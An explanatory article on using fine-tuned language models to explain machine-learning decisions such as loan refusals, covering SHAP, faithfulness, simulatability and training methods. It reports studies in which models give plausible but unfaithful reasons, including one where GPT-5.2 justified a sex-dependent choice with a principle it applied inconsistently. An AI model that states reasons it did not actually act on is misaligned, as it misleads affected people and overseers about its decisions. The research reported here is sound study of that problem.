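# Fine-tuning language models to explain AI decisions

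## The decision, the model that explains it, and the reader

Banks, employers and schools use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a place, and engineers use similar models to predict when a battery will fail. Many of these models combine their inputs in ways that even specialists struggle to follow. People affected by a decision usually want a reason, and sometimes the law entitles them to one. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives a person affected by a high-risk system, such as credit scoring, the right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the system's role in the decision.

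Explainable AI research aims to supply such reasons, and has mostly presented them as numbers and charts. Few loan applicants can do much with a chart, so developers have begun to give the numbers to a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text), which writes a paragraph for a particular reader, such as the applicant or the loan officer who has to sign off the refusal.

Researchers disagree about how to prepare a language model to explain a decision. Some prompt a general model, giving it instructions without changing its weights (the learned numbers inside it). Others fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data from lending, energy or medicine. Of those who fine-tune, some train a separate model to write the explanation, while others train a single model to make the decision and explain it. Some researchers would not rely on generated explanations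 at all, however the model was trained.

### One model or two

The *decision model* is the model whose output needs explaining, such as a credit-scoring model. The *explainer* is the language model that writes the explanation.

The model that makes a decision and the model that explains it are often different. In the pipeline that Van den Bulck and colleagues built, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) predicts whether an applicant is a bad credit risk. A separate program then computes how much each input pushed that prediction up or down. The language model receives a prompt containing the applicant's details, the averages among accepted applicants, the predicted probability, the three most influential inputs with their figures, and instructions on what to write. It has no access to the forest, so whatever it writes about the decision must come from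 the prompt or from what it has already learned about lending in general.

One language model can also make the decision and explain it. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes LEXMA, a system for loan approvals in which the model writes an internal reasoning trace, then an explanation for the reader, and then the decision. Other designs use a different order. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes systems that predict and then explain, systems that explain and then predict, and systems that learn to generate both within one framework. An explanation can influence the decision only if it comes first.

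### Attributions, and an invented loan

An *attribution* is a number that records how much one input feature raised or lowered a particular output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used way to compute attributions. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's average output and its output for the case being explained.

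The procedure runs as follows. Start out knowing nothing about the applicant, so that the best guess at the score is the average over everybody. This is the base value. Now disclose one feature, and the expected score moves. Disclose another and it moves again, until every feature is on the table and the expected score equals the actual one. Each feature gets the movement that its own disclosure caused. That movement can depend on which features came earlier, so SHAP takes the mean over every possible order. In symbols, for a model with a set *F* of *M* features, the attribution of feature *i* is

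$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* stands for the expected output when one knows only the features in the set *S*. The bracket holds the movement that feature *i* causes, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

From this it follows that the contributions add up to the output:

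$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i$$

with φ₀ as the base value. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one additive scheme has it together with two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature whose contribution grows when somebody changes the model never loses attribution as a result.

In an invented example, a lender's decision model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.50. The model uses income, debt ratio (here, debts divided by assets) and length of credit history. The figures for one applicant are below.

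| | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Base value (average over all applicants) | | 0.60 |
| Income | +0.05 | 0.65 |
| Debt ratio | −0.25 | 0.40 |
| Short credit history | −0.10 | 0.30 |

The final score is 0.30, and the lender refuses the loan. The −0.25 for the debt ratio is a mean over the six orders in which the three features can be disclosed. Suppose disclosing the debt ratio lowers the expected score by 0.20 in the two orders where it comes first, by 0.25 in the two where it comes second, and by 0.30 in the two where it comes last. The mean of these six reductions is 0.25.

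The +0.05 for income means that this applicant's actual income raised the score relative to the base value. Readers can easily mistake it for a prediction of how a higher income would change the score.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Here are two letters that an explainer might write to the applicant. The first:

> We refused your application mainly because your debts are high compared with what you own. Your short credit history also lowered your score. Your income raised it, but not enough to reach the score we require.

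And the second:

> We refused your application because your income is too low.

An explanation is *plausible* if readers find it sensible and convincing. It is *faithful* if it names what actually drove the decision model's output. Both letters are plausible, but if the table describes the decision model accurately, only the longer one is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers routinely failed to distinguish the two properties, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when legal consequences depend on it. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the same definitions to language models that explain their own answers.

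A third property is usefulness. An explanation is *useful* if it improves what the reader does next, such as catching a wrong decision or fixing the problem that got the application rejected. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the quality of the text, which includes coherence and comprehensibility. The letter about income scores well on quality, but an applicant who believed it might spend a year seeking better pay without reducing their debts.

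An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. Van den Bulck and colleagues found this with a well-known dataset of German loan applications from the 1970s. Their random forest counted both a "critical" credit history and the lack of a checking account in the applicant's favour. A faithful letter would have to tell some applicants that their critical credit history had helped them, which many would take for a mistake. But such a letter could be useful to the lender's staff, because it points to something in the data or the model that someone should check.

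Unlike faithfulness, usefulness depends on the reader. The longer of the two letters could help the applicant, but a loan officer who already has the table and whose job is to spot wrong refusals learns nothing from that letter. This is one reason for *tailoring*, which means fitting an explanation's content, detail, wording and advice to a kind of reader.

The remaining combination is an explanation that is useful but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate it with a thought experiment about a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words. When the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon trust the highlights that look better, and their decisions improve, although none of the highlights reflects how the model worked. In lending, an explainer might happen to write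 smooth letters for sound refusals and clumsy ones for mistaken refusals. Officers would then overturn the mistaken refusals, but for no good reason. Better decisions by readers therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful.

Readers also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. Researchers have looked for a test that does not depend on how convincing the explanation is. A common choice is *simulatability*, which is how well someone who has read the explanation can predict the decision model's output on other inputs.

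*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) describes an early form of the test, forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) points out that many explanations give the output away. For example, a letter that opens with "We refused your application" states the decision the reader is supposed to predict. Asking about a changed input avoids this problem. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does so in two phases for models that answer questions. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation added, and any gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped.

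In the loan case, suppose the changed application shows the same person with most of the debts paid off, and the decision model scores it 0.55. A reader of the faithful letter would correctly expect an approval, while a reader of the income letter would expect another refusal. If instead the debts stay the same, the income doubles and the score is 0.35, the income letter would lead its reader to wrongly expect an approval. Simulatability is still slightly weaker than faithfulness, because an explanation could describe a pattern in the outputs without describing what produces it. But simulatability can be measured, and Sun notes that some researchers now train models to score well on it.

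### Where faithfulness can break

When the explainer is a separate model, it writes its text from attributions derived from the decision model. The explanation can be distorted either when the attributions are derived or when the explainer turns them into text.

The first problem in going from model to attribution is how to compute *v(S)*. To compute an expected score from income alone, SHAP has to fill in the features it treats as unknown, and there are two main ways to do this. Conditional SHAP averages over people whose known features match the applicant's. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from the population at large, as if the features were independent.

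*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that conditional and interventional SHAP both have failings when features depend on one another. Conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never uses, if that feature carries information about one the model does use. The sign of that attribution can flip between two equally valid datasets. When several features encode the same fact, each also gets a smaller share of the attribution. Interventional SHAP queries the model on combinations of feature values that do not follow the patterns in the real data. In lending, a postcode could therefore appear in the table for a model that ignores postcodes, because postcode predicts income, which the model uses. Part of a score's breakdown could also rest on made-up applicants, such as a nineteen-year-old with thirty years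 of credit history.

SHAP can fail in an even simpler case, with only two yes-or-no features, A and B. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model that outputs 1 whenever A is 1. When A is 0, the output is 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0. When both features are 1, the output is 1 and can change only if A changes. Yet SHAP gives A an attribution of exactly 0 and B an attribution of 0.25. Disclosing A first raises the expected output from the base value of 0.75 to 1 (+0.25), while disclosing A after B lowers it from 1.25 to 1 (−0.25), and the two changes cancel. The base value and attributions still sum to the output (0.75 + 0 + 0.25 = 1), so checking the adding-up rule would not reveal the problem.

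Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the usual SHAP scores can mislead, and they propose a corrected version. However, their examples are tiny constructed models, which do not show how often this happens with real credit models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against refuting explanation methods by counterexample. They argued that every explanation is an approximation that loses some information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which kinds of input. A lender would have to measure this for SHAP in its own system.

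The step from attribution to text is easier to check, because the text can be compared with the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain adverse decisions from four datasets, and scored whether each text gave the right value, rank and direction of influence for the top three features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the direction right 98.6% of the time and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the direction errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the applicant as a reason for the refusal, the same mistake as in the letter about income. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods.

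The researchers trace the errors to two causes. First, the language model can follow its general expectations instead of the figures. In a dataset on employee turnover, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability. Second, the language model can invent a reason for the bad outcome when the figures contain none. In a third of the cases in a dataset on school students, all three top features pointed towards a pass, yet two Mistral AI models described some of these features as risks. They wrote that students who had never failed a class had a record of past challenges. Such cases are probably more common in this experiment than in practice, since the researchers treated a predicted 10% chance of failing as enough for an adverse decision.

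Software can catch many of these errors. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, sign and value that a draft gives for each feature, compares them with the SHAP table and reports every mismatch so that the writing model can revise. This check would catch the sign error in the income letter. Passing it shows only that the text matches the table. Van den Bulck and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean faithfulness to the SHAP values, and a text can reproduce those values perfectly while inheriting every fault of the step that produced them.

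A model that both decides and explains has no such table unless somebody computes one. Its explanation comes from the same weights as its decision, but that does little to guarantee that the explanation reflects how it decided. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than four women and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to act.

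### How the training works

Fine-tuning covers several methods, and they differ most in the data they need.

*Supervised fine-tuning* needs worked examples, each pairing an input with the text the model should produce. For a loan explainer, these could be several thousand attribution tables, each with a good letter attached. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce each next word of the letter. More examples do not automatically help. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, recounts an experiment in which 9,000 selected conversations made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a public collection. The content of the examples also limits what the model can learn. Jacovi and Goldberg single out generators trained on human-written explanations as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness, because the people who wrote the examples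 were describing what seemed sensible to them.

*Preference training* needs two or more answers to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, explains that, unlike in supervised training, the signal applies to the whole answer instead of one word at a time, and also shows the model what to avoid. The textbook warns that the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and that training can optimise it too far. For explanations, the choice of judge is critical. Judges who see the two letters but not the table could easily prefer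 the one about income, which is shorter and firmer.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, needs prompts and some means of scoring an answer, but no model answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), each answer gets a score, and training then reinforces those that beat the group's average and discourages the rest. The adjustment for answer *i* with score *r* depends on

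$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the explainer writes four letters for the refused applicant, and a checking program scores each letter 1 if every sign is right and 0 otherwise. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct letters get +1 and the others −1. If all four letters had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from comparing them. An older method, PPO, needs another network of similar size to estimate the expected score; GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory. The score can come from a trained reward model or a fixed rule, and the model will learn whatever the score rewards. If the rule checks signs against the SHAP table, the model will learn to agree with the table.

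*Adapters* reduce the memory needed for any of this training. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added ones. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin grids of weights to a large grid. For a large grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or nearly 17 million weights, two thin grids of width 8 hold about 65,000 in total. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning and a third of the memory. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the fixed weights, and Türkoğlu cites a 65-billion-weight model fine-tuned in under 48 gigabytes of memory.

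Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that even very small adapters match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing that result, reports that adapters need about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning. A developer can also keep several adapters for one base model. LEXMA has two, which let its designers adjust the tone for consumers without changing how the model decides whether to approve loans.

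## The case for fine-tuning a separate model to write explanations

A lender can fine-tune a separate model, usually a small language model, to explain decisions without changing the model that makes them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that general models handle professional terms and conventions inconsistently, and that training on text from the field corrects this. Supporters of this approach also object to older systems that fill in prewritten templates, because a template cannot answer a question nobody foresaw. A small model can also run on the lender's own machines, which keeps costs down and applicants' data private.

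### Putting attributions into sentences

Programs were turning tables into text long before modern language models existed, mostly with handwritten rules. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions* (2023), Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei instead fine-tuned T5 and BART, two text models with at most a few hundred million weights, tiny by today's standards.

Eight computer scientists wrote the training examples by describing charts of attributions in prose, averaging 188 words per description. The charts covered 40 datasets and ten kinds of decision model, and the attributions came from SHAP and three other methods. The researchers checked 700 descriptions against the charts, kept the 469 accurate ones and trained on 328 of those.

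Before training, they replaced each feature name with a shuffled code such as F4, and a program restored the real names after the model had written its text. They wanted the model to learn to describe attribution tables on any subject. Reshuffling the codes also gave them ten versions of each training example. But a model given only "F4" cannot identify whether the feature is income or the acidity of a wine, so it cannot use knowledge of the field in its explanation.

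The texts were fluent but often wrong. The researchers checked every sentence in 30 explanations from each of eight versions of BART. Depending on the version, 25% to 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense. Sentences that named the most influential features had errors 3% to 22% of the time, compared with 49% to 91% for sentences with phrases like "all the remaining features". For an employee who the decision model predicted would quit, one version named three features that pointed towards quitting and wrote that all the others pointed the other way. The expert's description of the same chart lists four more that pointed towards quitting.

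Some errors reversed the direction of a feature's effect. In one case, a decision model had labelled a house "Basic" rather than "Luxury", and the explainer wrote that the house's yard strongly supported the label, when the yard had counted against it. Van den Bulck and colleagues blamed some of the reversals in their own experiment on the language model's general expectations. Here, the explainer misread the table. Expectations about yards cannot have caused the error, because the explainer saw only a code in place of the word "yard".

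The same models did better when they only had to look up answers in a table. The researchers trained them on 27,000 made-up attribution tables, each with a question from one of eight templates, such as which of the top four features are positive. T5 answered 91% of the questions correctly and BART 73%. T5 got 99% right when asked for the value of a single feature, but only 73% when asked to list the least important features.

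Burton and colleagues also compared their models with a fixed template. The tuned models scored 0.14 to 0.18 on BLEU, which measures how many runs of words a text shares with a reference text, in this case one written by experts. The template scored 0.05. But BLEU doesn't measure accuracy, and the template would have scored much higher than the models on that, since it copies its lists of positive and negative features directly from the attributions.

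### A chatbot for battery health

By 2025 researchers had much larger open models to tune, and they wanted these models to do more than describe a chart. Bokstaller, Altheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability*, built a chatbot that explains predictions of a battery's state of health, meaning its condition compared with when it was new. They objected that earlier systems such as TalkToModel, which answer from templates, could only list attributions, and they wanted theirs to connect attributions with what engineers know about batteries.

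The decision model is a set of decision trees built with CatBoost. When a user uploads battery data, the decision model predicts the battery's state of health and SHAP computes the attributions. The system adds both to the prompt every time the user asks a question. The explainer is Llama-2-13b-chat, a Meta model with 13 billion weights.

The researchers first showed an untuned version to about 20 people. The audience felt that it struggled with detailed questions and with questions that asked it to apply its knowledge to something new, so the researchers decided to fine-tune it. They used adapters and trained in three steps, moving from general knowledge to the task itself:

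1. **Domain documents.** The model practised predicting the next word on nine documents about SHAP and nine about batteries, which the researchers had collected from websites, articles and papers.
2. **Summaries of SHAP findings.** The researchers studied the decision model's attributions across the whole dataset, for each battery type, and for the 15 most important features and how they interact. They wrote up what they found, and the model trained on that text in the same way.
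3. **Question-and-answer pairs.** A program generated examples, each with an instruction, the 20 most important features with their values and attributions, and the correct answer. The model learned to produce the answer.

After each step they tested the model on four texts that they had kept out of the training. Lower numbers are better.

| | Guide to SHAP (perplexity) | Battery articles (perplexity) | Summary of SHAP findings (perplexity) | Questions and answers (loss) |
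|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama 2 | 5.76 | 8.94 | 11.44 | 2.56 |
| After domain documents | 5.32 | 7.91 | 9.94 | 2.31 |
| After summaries of SHAP findings | 5.32 | 7.93 | 9.81 | 2.31 |
| After question-and-answer pairs | 5.35 | 7.92 | 9.93 | 1.12 |

The domain documents produced nearly all of the improvement in perplexity, and the question-and-answer pairs cut the loss by half. The summaries of SHAP findings, meant to teach the explainer how the decision model behaves overall, made almost no difference. Bokstaller and colleagues suspect that the summaries contained little that the explainer had not already learned from the domain documents.

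### What perplexity measures

*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. The model goes through the text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

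where the probability is the one the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 5.76 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 5.76 equally likely tokens. It gave the correct token a probability of about 17%, taking the geometric mean. After training on the domain documents, that rose to about 19% for the SHAP guide, and from about 11% to 13% for the battery articles.

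The loss in the last column is normally the natural logarithm of perplexity. If that holds here, the fall in loss from 2.31 to 1.12 means that perplexity fell from about 10 to about 3, which is a big change. However, the researchers generated the test questions in the same way as the training questions, so some of the improvement must come from the model learning what the answers look like.

A lower perplexity does not show that an explanation is true, partly because perplexity depends on the text used for the test. A model trained on thousands of letters that blame refusals on low income would predict the next such letter very well, whatever had caused the refusals.

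Perplexity is also an average, while the truth of an explanation can depend on one word. Suppose a correct 40-token letter contains the word "lowered" once, where "raised" would reverse the meaning. One explainer gives "lowered" a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and both assign the same probabilities to every other token. The second explainer would usually get the direction wrong, yet its perplexity on the letter is only about 6% higher. For comparison, training on the domain documents improved perplexity on the SHAP guide by 7.6%.

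These figures don't support Bokstaller and colleagues' conclusion that prompting alone cannot give the accuracy and understanding that a specialised field requires. None of the four tests checks a generated explanation against the SHAP values or includes an untuned model with the same documents in its prompt.

Sixty-one people also completed an online survey. They saw a SHAP chart of a battery prediction with a short explanation of how to read it, then a screenshot of the untuned chatbot's explanation, then the tuned chatbot's explanation. They rated each for clarity, ease of interpretation and mental effort. The tuned chatbot got the best ratings on all three, and its lead was largest among people who knew little about AI.

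Every participant saw the tuned chatbot last, after seeing the same attributions twice, so its explanation may have seemed clearer simply because of the repetition. The researchers say they fixed the order to minimise order effects, but a fixed order makes it impossible to separate those effects from the effect of the tuning. Showing the two chatbots in reverse order to half of the participants would have solved the problem. The survey also asked only for ratings, so it measured how plausible participants found the explanations but not whether they understood the battery better.

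The researchers report that the tuned chatbot sometimes made things up and struggled with terms from the field, even though better command of those terms is one of the main reasons to tune a model. For fields where good training text is scarce, they suggest having the system look up relevant documents when it answers, either alongside fine-tuning or instead of it.

### Running the explainer in-house

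The argument from privacy and cost requires only that tuned models write well enough on hardware the organisation already owns, even if the best general models write better. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI coach for dental hygiene, points out that a small local model avoids sending patients' details to an outside company. Small models are less capable than large ones, but adapters can recover some of the difference on a narrow task. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* notes that an organisation can also train the model locally, which matters when the training data is too sensitive to upload.

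Without fine-tuning, a small model can misreport the reasons for a decision. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a credit-scoring system that used Phi-2, an untuned model with 2.7 billion weights, to write its explanations. They chose Phi-2 because it runs on the same ordinary hardware as the scoring model, and the lender pays for an explanation of every application. The prompt included the four most influential features and their signs, and asked for two or three sentences without jargon or figures. In one case they checked, Phi-2 described three of the four features as raising the risk, although the attributions showed them lowering it.

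This is one case with an old model, and Pratama and Tseng did not go on to tune it. Their remedy is to check the text after the model writes it. They also found that the attribution for income was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the rest. An explainer that had learned only a general rule from lending documents, such as "income counts in the applicant's favour", would therefore often be wrong. It has to read the sign in each case. That is a different skill from knowing the field, and BART did not fully learn it from a few hundred good examples.

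Good examples are also hard to get. Burton and colleagues say that their 469 descriptions were the most they could afford to collect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* explains that developers now often have a larger model write the examples, which the developers then review. If the larger model is a hosted service and the examples describe real customers, the customers' data still leaves the organisation. This can also bias the evaluation, because the model that judges the explanations may favour a tuned model from its own family.

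### Explaining without a table

Burton's and Bokstaller's explainers both need a table of attributions for every explanation they write. In *GraphNarrator*, Pan, Xiong and colleagues (2024) wanted an explainer that needs attributions only during training. Their decision models were graph neural networks, which classify an item using its links to other items, such as the papers that a research paper cites. They argue that an outside language model has no information about how such a network reaches its decisions, so it must be trained on good explanations.

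No such explanations existed, so the researchers had a language model write them. It received the text of each paper and its neighbours, with an importance score attached to each word, and drafted an explanation. The researchers then scored each draft on three measures: how much it helped another language model fill in the important words when they were blanked out, how much it helped that model infer the network's prediction, and how short it was. They kept drafts in the top half on all three measures, trained the drafting model on them, and repeated the process. Finally, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the best drafts to produce the finished explainer, which receives only the text and the network's prediction.

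Across three datasets, a reader model could infer the network's prediction from the explanation 95% to 97% of the time. But the explainer had been told the prediction, and its training examples were selected for revealing it, so it could do well just by naming the category. In a more informative test on one dataset, Pan and colleagues left out the importance scores. The reader model still inferred the prediction 97% of the time, and the score for recovering the most important words fell only from 0.418 to 0.402. Apart from the predictions, the importance scores were the system's only information about how the network worked, so most of the measured quality must have come from elsewhere, probably from the language model's own sense of what the papers were about.

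### Imitating the decision model

An explainer can also learn how the decision model behaves by imitating it. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) did this with a recommender, a model that suggests products based on a customer's earlier purchases. They trained the recommender, froze it, and then fine-tuned Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion weights, to reproduce the recommender's outputs. Given the titles of a customer's past purchases, Vicuna had to name the product that the recommender would suggest, whether or not the customer went on to buy it. It also had to rank five products in the recommender's order and predict whether the recommender would rate a product high or low. The researchers added product descriptions, and ordinary chatbot conversations to preserve Vicuna's general abilities. They asked Vicuna whether the customer would like a product, and why, only after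 this training.

The tuned model imitated the recommender fairly well. On video-game purchases, it matched the recommender's high or low rating 84% of the time. GPT-4 with two worked examples in its prompt matched it 63% of the time, and the untuned model 50%, no better than guessing.

The researchers then gave Vicuna more direct access to the recommender by replacing the titles with embeddings, the lists of a few hundred numbers that the recommender uses to summarise each customer. Agreement on high or low ratings rose to 94%, but the explanations got worse. GPT-4 rated them 1.67 out of 3, compared with 2.32 for the version that read titles and 2.07 for the untuned model. The explainer kept describing purchases that the customer had never made, because the embedding does not preserve enough detail to recover the real ones. A version with both titles and embeddings agreed 92% of the time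 and got the best explanation rating, 2.52.

These ratings need careful interpretation because any explanation with the wrong verdict scored zero, so part of the tuned models' advantage comes from guessing the recommender's verdict correctly more often. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training material for the versions that used embeddings. However, human raters who looked at 120 of the video-game cases found the same pattern.

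An explainer that has learned to imitate the lender's model can estimate what the refused applicant's score would be after paying off half of the debts. An attribution table cannot provide this estimate because it describes only one decision. Simulatability tests measure whether a reader can make the same kind of prediction, so a good imitator should in principle be able to pass on what it has learned.

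However, a model that has learned to copy another model's decisions accurately still generates its own reasons for them. In one of Lei and colleagues' examples, the recommender rejected the shooting game *Far Cry 2* for a customer. The explainer wrote that the customer preferred accessories to games and had bought nothing for the Xbox 360. This explanation is sensible, and it may be roughly the pattern the recommender had picked up. But the recommender had learned from sequences of purchases, and its training data did not include product titles.

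Lei and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained information about the recommender. They trained another model to predict the recommender's score from the explanation alone, and its squared error was 1.28 with the tuned explainer's explanations and 3.70 with the untuned model's. But the explanations in their examples open with "yes" or "no", which may account for much of the difference.

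In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) deal with this problem by hiding the decision from the explainer. The explainer receives only the situation, such as the state of a combat game or a multiple-choice question, and writes out its guess at the reasoning behind the decision. Other language models read this text and estimate how likely each possible decision is. The explainer gets a reward when the true decision looks likely, and each sentence gets credit for how much it raised that likelihood. Because language models are imperfect stand-ins for human readers, the researchers trained another model to smooth out those models' errors and used its estimates as the reward. Removing this model lowered performance by 6.9% to 12.4%. The full method beat other ways of training the explainer by 1.9% to 18.2%.

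The explainer can no longer score well by repeating a decision it was given, so it has to learn what the decision model tends to do. But it is still rewarded for any text that leads readers to the right decision, even if the text gives reasons the decision model never used.

How much this matters depends on how closely models that agree on answers also agree on reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this for eleven language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, they compared confidence in the answers, then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion changed that confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median pair scored 0.72 on answers and 0.45 on the effects of deletions. If a lender's model relies on length of credit history, an imitator could refuse nearly the same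 applicants by relying on age, since the two usually rise together.

None of these eleven models had been trained to imitate another, and training might bring their reasons closer together. Chlenski and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed once they accounted for the correct answers, and reversed where both models were right. Their method would still work as a check on an imitator. A lender could change one input at a time and see whether the explainer's predictions change with the decision model's.

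Some researchers prefer to imitate the original model with a simpler one that people can inspect. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), a decision tree learns to copy an agent's behaviour and an untuned language model describes the tree, so anyone can check the description against the tree. Lei and colleagues object that simple imitators often copy the original poorly. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) measures how closely the imitators match the original before interpreting them. Its random forests reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in scores from a language model that grades essays, so an explanation of the forests leaves out the remaining 5% to 19%.

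A separate explainer may be at a disadvantage when the decision model is a language model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to explain itself generally worked better than fine-tuning a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one.

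## The case for training one model to decide and explain

A separate explainer has to reconstruct another model's reasons from attributions or from that model's outputs. Some researchers would avoid this by training one language model to write an explanation before making the decision. A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so a decision that comes last can depend on the explanation. An explanation that helps produce a decision should therefore reflect it more closely than one written afterwards.

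The main example in lending is LEXMA, which Xiang Cheng, Wen Wang and Anindya Ghose present in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*. They object that SHAP and similar methods only approximate an already trained model and, because they need a table of features, cannot easily handle free text. They also accept that a language model's explanations can be plausible without being faithful. To address this, they have the model explain before it decides and reward it for correct decisions.

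### Explaining before or after deciding

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) compared the two orders on a language task. The system must label the second of two sentences as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. For example, a sentence in which an adult walks away empty-handed contradicts one in which the adult holds a stick. More than 6,000 paid workers wrote explanations for about 570,000 such pairs, and the researchers trained small neural networks on the pairs and explanations.

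One system predicted the label and then wrote an explanation for it. The other used two networks: one wrote an explanation for a pair of sentences, and the other chose a label from that explanation alone. Explaining first lowered label accuracy from 83.96% to 81.71%, but it produced more correct explanations. Researchers marked the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs with the right label, and found 64.27% correct when the system explained first and 34.68% when it predicted first.

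The order does not account for all of that gap. The better system also had an attention mechanism, which let it look back at individual words, and it scored 49.8% without it. The researchers had also chosen the predict-first system's settings based on its labels rather than its explanations. An explanation counted as "correct" if a person judged it valid, which does not make it faithful.

The explain-first design has one safeguard, because the network that chose the label received only the explanation. A lender could copy this by having one model write a letter about the applicant and another decide from the letter alone. Facts about the applicant could then affect the decision only through the letter. But the first model might still reach a refusal for one reason and write a letter that gives another.

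Later researchers applied the idea to large language models. *STRUX* (2024), for example, describes fine-tuning a language model on knowledge from the field so that it prioritizes the right supporting facts. LEXMA still explains before it decides, but it drops the safeguard. It has access to the whole loan file when it decides, so its decision need not depend on the explanation it wrote.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *causally faithful* if the decision depends on it, and *explanatorily faithful* if it accurately describes how the model decided. An explanation that comes after the decision cannot be causally faithful, but it can still be accurate, which is mainly what a refused applicant needs.

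One experiment suggests that explaining first can even make explanations less accurate. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) compares the two orders in eight models that answer questions about images. The researchers deleted one object from each image, such as a backpack, and measured how far the probabilities of the possible answers moved:

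$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left|p_k - p'_k\right|$$

where *p* and *p′* are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the deletion. If deleting a fact from a loan file lowered the probability of refusal from 70% to 45%, the shift would be 0.25. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentioned the object. A model that mentions objects regardless of their effect would score about zero.

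On the two sets of images, explanations averaged 0.303 and 0.264 when they came after the answer, and 0.200 and 0.129 when they came before it. Answering first did better in all 16 comparisons. The advantage was nearly as large when the researchers counted only images where both orders gave the same answer.

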